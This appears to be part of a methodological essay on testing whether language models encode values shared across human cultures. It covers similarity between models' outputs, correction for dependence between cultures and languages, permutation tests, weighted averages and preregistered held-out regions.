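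Yax and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with genetics is imperfect. Biologists usually build trees of living species whose common ancestors are extinct, whereas Mistral 7B is still in use alongside its descendants. Chat services also add hidden text to prompts, which distorts comparisons between models. A tree also cannot properly represent a model that started from one company's base model and then learned from another company's outputs. The distances predicted about half of the variation in models' test scores, so two models may be close partly because they are equally good at mathematics. For a study of values, the table of similarities may be more useful than the tree, because it can serve as a proximity matrix for models. The researcher should check it with moral texts, since similarity in mathematics may be a poor guide to similarity in values.

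### How alike models' answers are

More recent studies have measured similarity in longer answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a social media page. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as a perfect match. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, scored 0.81 with GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that developers may share data sources, or that one model's output may have ended up in another's training text, but they could not check either explanation.

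These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to the same prompt normally are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of answers to the same prompt had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. Much of the apparent agreement therefore comes from answering the same prompt. This doesn't explain all of it, because the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

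Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river. They calculated an effective number of ideas, which is the number of equally common ideas that would give the same variety:

effective number = e^(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

Here *p* is the share of each idea. Excluding answers that offered several metaphors lowered the result from 6.2 to 1.9. With those answers excluded, fifteen models from three companies had less variety than two equally popular ideas would give. People also compare time to a river, so the models may have picked up the metaphor from people or from each other, and the count does not distinguish between these sources.

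In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) gave 23 open models 390 prompts in 13 languages and compared their answers with about three human answers to each prompt. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. Models' answers were more alike than people's in every language except Basque. The better a model translated into a language, the more it tended to repeat itself in that language, so improving a model's Swahili might not make its Swahili answers more varied.

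The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which may have affected the comparison. Davey and colleagues checked for an effect of length when they compared repeated answers from one model, but not when they compared different models. Ten of the 13 languages are European, and few of the prompts in any of these studies ask about values. The results are good evidence that models are not independent, but they do not measure how dependent the models' moral answers are. If the answers of twenty models had a correlation of 0.5, the formula used for the effective number of cultures would give about two independent models. A similarity of 0.75 between texts is not this kind of correlation, so it cannot be used in the formula.

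Haslett and colleagues found that ten Chinese models and ten American models all answered like Americans. Common web archives or distillation could have produced the same result repeatedly, so the finding does not count as twenty independent confirmations of American values or of anything else.

### A model trained on one culture

A model trained only on text from one culture would, if it learned that culture's values perfectly, match every value that all cultures share. Success on shared values therefore cannot show that a model has learned from many cultures. The result is equally probable whether the model learned from one culture or many, so it has a Bayes factor of 1.

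The problem is worse if the researcher uses the model to discover which values are universal. Suppose the culture holds 50 values, of which 30 are universal and 20 are its own. If the model can transfer what it has learned across languages, it will endorse all 50 in every prompt language. A researcher who took agreement between languages as a sign of universality would wrongly classify 20 of the 50 as universal, and adding more languages would not help.

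The difference is hard to notice in real survey data. Rystrøm and colleagues compared countries by the share of people who favoured each position in the World Values Survey. Among countries where people speak one of the study's four test languages, most pairs had correlations between 0.7 and 0.95. A model that copied one of these countries exactly would therefore look quite well aligned with most of the others.

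| Who holds the value | A model that learned from one dominant culture | A model that learned what many cultures share |
|---|---|---|
| All cultures | Endorses it in every language | Endorses it in every language |
| Only the dominant culture | Endorses it in every language | Endorses it in few languages, if any |
| Nearly all cultures except the dominant one | Does not endorse it | Endorses it in most languages |

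The last row gives the most useful test, because a model cannot learn a value from a dominant culture that lacks it. Purity may be close to such a value, since many people in rich Western countries care less about it than people elsewhere do. The low estimates of concern for purity in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* are what we would expect if the dominant source were Western, although they were for named countries and were not default answers.

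### Controls

The best control would be a set of models with the same architecture, each trained on writing in a different language, with translations, scripture from abroad and the output of other models removed. Each model would also need separate fine-tuning by people from the culture concerned, or no fine-tuning, because shared raters would make the models dependent again. If Chinese, Arabic and Hindi models built this way all endorsed a value, transfer from English inside the network could not explain the agreement.

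Such a set would be small. Aksoy notes that single-language models are practical only for languages with plenty of text and computing power. Many of these languages belong to large states that have traded, fought and translated each other's books for centuries. The languages of more isolated peoples would be more useful, but little of their text would remain after the developer removed translations. Even ten models with fully independent sources would leave an upper bound of 26% on the share of cultures without the value. Separate training would not make the cultures independent, so the researcher would still have to correct for their shared history.

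Existing attempts are partial. Rakshit and colleagues compared BERT and RoBERTa, which were trained mainly on English, with multilingual versions of the same architecture and size. The multilingual versions represented the language family tree more accurately. The same comparison would suit a study of values, but Rakshit and colleagues examined only languages. Their study also shows how hard it is to keep other languages out of the training data, since small versions of Pythia began to reflect the family tree within the first 100 steps of training.

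An easier option is to use a mostly English model as a baseline. OLMo-2 is a reasonable candidate because anyone can inspect its training data. The researcher would put the same questions to OLMo-2 and to a multilingual model of similar ability, and count only how much more closely the multilingual model matches people around the world. If the two do equally well, the multilingual model's success is no evidence that it learned anything from the other cultures. The comparison should cover only languages that both models handle well, which for OLMo-2 probably excludes Arabic and Hindi.

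Even this baseline reflects more than one culture, because people in India, Nigeria and Malaysia also write in English. Of the ten pages that Farid and colleagues matched most often to OLMo-2's Hindi answers, nine were in English, and most of those came from India or dealt with South Asia. An English model may therefore encode some information about Indian values without having learned much Hindi, and subtracting its score would hide some of what the multilingual model had learned from Indian writers.

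## Running a corrected test on language-model evidence

A few studies of language models already correct for some of the dependence between cultures or languages. Most of them measure how well a model captures differences, not whether it has learned what all cultures share. A test of universal values can still borrow their methods and avoid some of their mistakes.

### Countries inside three models

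*The Culture Within* looked for cultural differences in the activations of three fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B. The research team compiled 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries, such as what a host in Indonesia should do with a wrapped present. They named the country in an English prompt, recorded the model's activations just before it began to answer, and averaged them for each country. They then measured how far apart these averages were.

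To compare this with people, the team gave each country a profile of 35 numbers from the World Values Survey, consisting of its average answers to 33 questions and its two coordinates on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Both kinds of data existed for 43 countries, which form 903 pairs. Countries with similar survey profiles tended to be close together inside the models.

| Correlation between model distances and survey distances | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
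|---|---|---|---|
| At the layer chosen beforehand | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Same layer, corrected for geography | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| At the best layer | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Best layer, corrected for geography | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The correction accounted for the distance between two countries and whether they lie in the same region and subregion, but not for language ancestry. Australia and Britain are on opposite sides of the world, so even after this correction they appear more similar than their geography predicts, in both the survey and the model. Some of the remaining correlation may therefore come from shared languages and colonial history. The team could check this by adding a matrix of linguistic proximity to the correction.

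The table also shows why researchers should make their choices in advance. The team picked one layer per model in an exploratory run on separate data, and reported that layer's results even though other layers did better. If they had picked the best layer afterwards, Gemma's correlation would have nearly doubled.

These correlations are evidence that the models encode some of the differences between countries. The team subtracted the average of all 75 countries from each country's activations, which removes whatever the countries have in common, so the correlations can't show whether the models have learned shared values. The three models also don't provide independent evidence. Their arrangements of the countries correlated with one another at 0.70 to 0.86, and the team suspects that all three learned from similar descriptions of countries.

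The team also found that when the prompt named no country, the models' written advice matched the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other 70. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points. In all three models, naming the United States changed the activations less than naming any other country, which suggests that the models default to something close to the United States when no country is named. Gift-giving customs are not values, but these results are a reason to expect a Western default in similar models.

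### Word meanings in 81 languages

Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, corrected for geography and language relatedness together. They wanted to know whether 81 languages relate 196 basic words to one another in the same way. Two older multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R-large, turned each word into a list of numbers. For each language, the researchers ranked all pairs of words by similarity, so that "four" and "five" might come near the top and "four" and "sharp" near the bottom. They then correlated the rankings for every two languages and subtracted the result from 1 to get a dissimilarity. Their regression was

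dissimilarity_ij = α + β₁ × geographic distance_ij + β₂ × language distance_ij + ½(*u*_i + *u*_j) + *e*_ij

Here *u*_i is an effect for language *i*, and it appears in every pair that includes that language. Each slope (β) gives the change in dissimilarity when one kind of distance rises by a standard deviation and the other stays the same. The researchers estimated separate slopes for four groups of words.

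| Group of words | Geographic slope, mBERT | Geographic slope, XLM-R | Language slope, mBERT | Language slope, XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socio-cultural | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.023 | 0.019 |
| Body, people and perception | −0.002 | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| Nature and motion | −0.005 | −0.002 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| Grammar | 0.001 | −0.002 | 0.026 | 0.016 |

Less closely related languages differed more in all four groups of words and in both models. The socio-cultural words were the only group in which geographically distant languages also differed more in both models, and there the slope for geography was about half the slope for relatedness. The slopes are small in absolute terms, but a drop of 0.023 is almost a fifth of the average correlation between two languages' rankings of socio-cultural words in mBERT, which was only about 0.13. A correction for geography alone, like the one in *The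 Culture Within*, would have missed most of this pattern.

The study uses "socio-cultural" loosely, to include colours, numerals, words for time, and adjectives such as "long" and "sharp", so it is more useful for its method than for what it shows about values. However, the socio-cultural words had the most similar relations across languages of any group, yet also varied most consistently with geography. This suggests looking for the same pattern in values, since a value could be widely shared and still vary from region to region.

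The language slopes should be interpreted with some caution. Wang and colleagues measured relatedness by how similar basic words sound, but borrowing can affect this similarity as well as shared descent. Both models also process words as pieces of spelling, so languages might get similar results partly because their words look alike. The researchers did not preregister their analysis.

### Earlier designs

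*Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) used a separate word model for each of 41 languages. Each model was trained only on that language's Wikipedia, so nothing could transfer between languages inside a shared network. This is a small version of the control that a study of values needs. Content could still pass between languages through the training text, because Wikipedia's editors translate articles.

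For each of 1,010 meanings, the researchers took a word's 100 nearest neighbours in one language and checked whether their translations were also near the word's translation in the other. The words closest to "beautiful" in English included "colourful", "love" and "delicate", but their French translations were much further from "beau", so the two words aligned poorly. Words aligned better between languages whose speakers had more similar cultures, as measured by 92 non-linguistic traits. This held after the researchers accounted for geographic distance and language history.

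To handle dependence, Thompson and colleagues grouped languages by family and area, a kind of correction that left many false positives in simulations by Claessens and colleagues. Thompson and colleagues' benchmark is a better example to follow. They compared English with itself, using two different collections of text, and the average alignment was only 0.53, so a score of 0.4 between two languages is much closer to a perfect match than it looks.

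A follow-up, *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023), used Wikipedia articles in 35 languages and English-test essays by 38,500 native speakers of those languages. It found that meanings vary with geographical, environmental and cultural distance. If traces of a writer's first language survive in English essays, a model trained only on English may still pick up something of other cultures, which makes it an imperfect stand-in for a model of one culture.

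In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019) grouped 2,474 languages into 20 families to account for shared ancestry. They then compared which emotions share a word. Persian, for example, has one word for both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa has one for both grief and anxiety. Families that were geographically closer had more similar patterns, with a correlation of −0.26 between distance and similarity. But 20 families make 190 pairs, and their significance test treated all 190 as independent. A correlation of this size passes the usual 5% test only if the pairs provide as much information as at least 58 independent pairs, which is far from certain.

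Their test for universal structure is closer to what a study of values needs, because they ran it separately in 19 of the families. Pleasantness best explained which emotions grouped together in 13 families, and physical arousal did in the other six. A pattern that recurs across separate families is better evidence than a high average over all languages. But even if the 19 families were fully independent, the upper bound on exceptions would be 15%. The ratings of pleasantness and arousal also came from a single group of 200 online participants.

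### Why 903 pairs are not 903 observations

Each of the 43 countries in *The Culture Within* appears in 42 of the 903 pairs. If a poor translation distorts Japan's survey answers, all 42 distances involving Japan change. Each pair shares a country with 82 others. If the correlation between such pairs is 0.25, the formula for the effective number of cultures gives 903 / (1 + 82 × 0.25), or 42. The average of all 903 distances would then be no more precise than the average of 42 independent ones.

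Political scientists have the same difficulty with data on trade and war. Carlson, Incerti and Aronow (2021), in *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations*, reanalysed six years of a leading journal's articles on pairs of countries. The published standard errors were on average about half as large as those that accounted for pairs sharing a country, but 67% of the significant findings remained significant after the correction.

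Their correction allows two country pairs to be correlated if they share a country and assumes that they are otherwise uncorrelated, an assumption stated in *Inference with Dyadic Data* (2015). Galton's problem violates this assumption. Denmark–Japan and Sweden–South Korea share no country, but Denmark resembles Sweden and Japan resembles South Korea, so the two distances will probably be similar. *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression* (2026) adds that with few countries, the corrected standard errors tend to be noisy and too small.

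*The Culture Within* used a permutation test instead. The team shuffled the country labels on the model's distances 2,000 times, moving all of a country's distances together, and recalculated the correlation after each shuffle. This breaks any link between the model and the survey but keeps the dependence between pairs that share a country. At most one of the 2,000 shuffles produced a correlation as strong as the one in the real data, so the p-value was 0.0005 for every model.

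But shuffling also separates Sweden from Denmark, so the test compares the real correlation with what would happen if neighbouring countries were no more alike than any others. In *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, Guillot and Rousset (2011) simulated pairs of unrelated variables that each clustered in space. With the strongest clustering and 50 sites, a test that should give 5% false positives gave between 25% and 40%. With 200 sites, the rate reached 55%. Controlling for the distance between sites did little to help, and Guillot and Rousset expect the same problem when variables cluster by descent.

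The p-value of 0.0005 is therefore too low, although the correlations may still reflect real knowledge. The same doubt applies to Bonikowski's study of trade and values, which also relied on shuffling countries.

Guillot and Rousset suggest statistical models with correlated errors as an alternative. For data on pairs of languages, the language effects in Wang's regression are a good start. If Basque is unlike every other language, its effect absorbs what its 80 pairs have in common. But these effects are independent of one another, so they do not account for the resemblance between the Spanish–Hindi and Portuguese–Bengali pairs. Letting the effects correlate according to a proximity matrix would account for this too.

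### A weighted average for four countries

The problem of overlapping pairs disappears if the researcher compares the model with one country at a time. Suppose that agreement is the share of survey questions on which the model's default answer falls on the same side as a country's majority. Countries A, B and C are closely related, and their agreement with the model is 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86. Country D is unrelated to them, and its agreement is 0.50. The plain average is

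(0.90 + 0.88 + 0.86 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.785

Three of the four numbers come from one cultural lineage. Generalised least squares weights each country by how much independent information it adds. It starts from a table of correlations, which the researcher would base on a proximity matrix.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
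| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The weights must satisfy one condition for each row: multiplying every entry in the row by the weight of its column and adding up the results must give 1. By symmetry A, B and C have the same weight *w*, so

*w* + 0.8*w* + 0.8*w* = 1, and *w* = 1 / 2.6 = 0.385

D has no relatives, so its weight is 1. The sum of the weights is the effective number of countries:

3 × 0.385 + 1 = 2.15

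The weighted average is then

(0.385 × (0.90 + 0.88 + 0.86) + 1 × 0.50) / 2.15 = 0.704

Together, the three related countries count as only 1.15 independent countries. D gets 46% of the total weight, and A, B and C get 18% each.

The same method works for the share of cultures that hold a value. Macklin-Cordes and Round give an example with three related languages that put the verb last and an unrelated one that does not. Weighting each related language at 0.2 and the unrelated one at 0.4 lowers the verb-last share from 75% to 60%.

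For species on a family tree, a weighted average estimates the trait of their common ancestor if the trait has drifted at random. *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation* (2008) found that 49 mammal species gave only as much information about that ancestral trait as about six independent species would. An ancestral level of agreement with a language model means nothing, because the ancestors of countries A, B and C never took a survey. It makes more sense to read 0.704 as the agreement to expect from a new country unrelated to any of the four. It is not the agreement of the average person, which would require weighting by population, or the share of countries that agree with the model.

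The estimate is also very uncertain. If countries' agreement scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.2 / √2.15, or 0.14, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.97. The choice of correlation among A, B and C matters less. The average would be 0.728 with a correlation of 0.5 and 0.690 with a correlation of 1, whereas leaving out D would raise it to 0.88. A bad translation in one isolated country could therefore distort the average more than a poor guess about relatedness, so researchers should check the data from such countries especially carefully.

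The researcher should report the lowest lineage score as well as the average, because even an accurate average is not enough to support a universal. Here the average is 0.704, but the model agrees with D only half the time, and a value found in nearly all cultures should not fail in an entire lineage.

### Setting up the test

A full test starts with a specific claim, for example that a model's default answers endorse five named values and that at least 90% of human cultures hold each of them. This claim specifies the values, the part of the model, the meaning of "universal" and a threshold. A vague claim such as "the model reflects human values" specifies none of these, so no result could disprove it. Another common error is to test whether values are present and then conclude that all cultures rank them the same way.

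The next step is to choose questions, some about the five values and others about subjects on which countries disagree, such as divorce. It also helps to include values that are weaker in the West than elsewhere. Questions, like cultures, can duplicate one another. Those about homosexuality, abortion and divorce may all measure a single attitude, so matching answers on all three should not count as three separate successes.

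The prompts should not describe what people in a country do, because even a harmless-looking sentence of background could decide the answer. In *The Culture Within*, between 58% and 75% of the models' written answers matched local custom when the prompt named only the country. When the prompt also contained a false statement about the custom, the figure fell to between 16% and 43%.

The researcher should look for cultures from distant lineages before adding more countries from familiar ones. In *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation*, 15 well-chosen species gave nearly as much information about the ancestor as all 49. The researcher can calculate the effective number of cultures before collecting any answers, using correlations from other values. The 90% threshold requires 29 effective cultures with no exceptions. If the planned sample is worth only 14, the researcher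 should find more lineages or lower the threshold to 80% before seeing the results.

At this point the researcher also sets aside two or more whole regions for a final check, and decides on the prompts, the treatment of refusals, the proximity matrices and the thresholds. Registering this plan in a public archive lets readers check that nothing changed later. The plan should also include the exact model version, because developers often replace their models.

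### Running the comparisons

The researcher then makes five comparisons in order. The first two test whether the model endorses values that people share. The next two test whether agreement between the model's languages is evidence about people. The last tests whether the results hold in new places. The thresholds in the table are examples.

| Comparison | Supports the claim | Counts against it | Leaves it open |
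|---|---|---|---|
| People in 29 effective cultures | No exceptions | Seven or more exceptions | One to six exceptions |
| The model's default answers on the five values | Endorsement in every language the model handles well | Clear rejection in one of those languages | Many refusals, or answers that depend on the wording |
| Shared and disputed questions | Answers vary across languages mainly where people disagree | Answers are equally uniform on both | Too few questions of either kind |
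| The model and American survey averages | The model fits unrelated cultures better | The model fits them no better, within a narrow margin | The interval includes both a clear lead and none |
| Regions set aside | Agreement at most 0.10 lower than elsewhere, with the whole interval inside that margin | Agreement more than 0.10 lower, with the whole interval outside it | The interval crosses the margin |

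For people, a wide range of exception counts leaves the result open. If exactly 10% of cultures lacked a value, a sample of 29 independent cultures would include six or more exceptions about 6% of the time and seven or more about 2% of the time, so six exceptions are not quite enough to reject the claim at the 5% level. A result near either limit deserves little confidence, because treating effective cultures as independent is an approximation. A missing record counts as neither an exception nor a success.

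To measure the model's default answers, the researcher repeats each question and varies its wording, as in any measurement of a model's values. The most common mistake is to count each language or model as an independent confirmation.

The comparison of shared and disputed questions is likely to be the hardest test to pass. The answers that Vicario and colleagues got from gpt-4o-mini would fail it, because they varied less than people's answers on divorce and more on political violence. A model whose answers vary this way is a poor guide to which values people share, even if it endorses all of those values.

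American survey averages provide a simple baseline. The researcher treats them as if they were a language model's answers and calculates their agreement with every other country. Suppose that in the four-country example they agree with A, B, C and D at 0.89, 0.87, 0.85 and 0.40. The model's lead is then 0.01 in each of the three related countries and 0.10 in D. The lead averages 0.03 unweighted and 0.05 with the same weights as before. Correcting for ancestry can therefore strengthen the evidence for a model as well as weaken it. Here nearly all of the lead comes from D, so the researcher would want more countries like D before believing it. A language model trained mostly on English can serve as a second baseline.

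The researcher also needs a realistic maximum for agreement, like the comparison of English with itself in Thompson's study. One way to estimate it is to split each country's respondents into two random halves and calculate how often their majorities agree. If the halves agree on 92% of the questions, a model that agrees with the country on 90% is close to the maximum.

All the averages and leads should come from a statistical model with correlated country effects. Claessens notes that these effects also work for yes-or-no answers, ordered scales, and several results per country. The tutorial's example, with only 36 countries, produced software warnings, so small samples need careful checks. Agreement scores usually vary between countries even when every country holds the value, so they can show how strongly related countries resemble each other when a plain record of which cultures hold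 the value would not.

The researcher should run the analysis with a matrix for language, with a matrix for geography and with both, and report all the results. Choosing the matrix that gives the best result is the same error as choosing the best layer. The analysis also needs an effect for prompt language, because an odd translation would affect every country prompted in that language.

### Regions set aside

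By this stage the researcher may have dropped a confusing question or reworded a prompt after trying it out. Each change fits the procedure more closely to the cultures used to develop it. Running the procedure on the regions set aside tests whether it works elsewhere, provided the researcher runs it only once and changes nothing afterwards. Any later analysis can still be useful, but the researcher should label it exploratory.

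*The Culture Within* did something similar when its team trained models to resist false statements about customs. They used data from 67 countries and left out eight. When given a false statement, the trained models still gave fitting answers 85% to 92% of the time for countries in the training data and 86% to 93% for the other eight. The models had evidently learned a general way of handling such statements, not just facts about particular countries. But the team chose the eight countries to be regionally diverse, so the training data probably still included countries closely related to most of them.

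A test of universal values needs a stricter separation between the development sample and the final check. If Sweden was in the development sample and Denmark is in the final check, the check is partly a repeat because their cultures are closely related. The researcher should hold out whole regions, along with any closely related cultures elsewhere. Holding out Latin America, for example, would mean holding out Spain and Portugal as well.

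A test supports the claim that regions are alike only if the whole interval for the difference between them lies inside the margin. People often treat a non-significant difference as proof, but it isn't enough. Suppose agreement is 0.88 in the development sample and 0.70 in the regions set aside, with an interval for the difference from −0.05 to 0.41. The difference is not significant, but it could be as large as 0.41, so the result leaves the claim open. Two regions may provide only as much evidence as a few independent cultures, so this check is better at detecting a failure than at proving that 90% of cultures hold a value.

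Although these regions are new to the researcher, the model's training data probably included text about them and may have included their survey results. The best protection is to use survey answers that became public only after the model's training ended. Even then, a model that had memorised an older wave of the survey could do well, because a country's values usually change slowly. The researcher can measure this effect by checking how well the older wave alone predicts the new answers.
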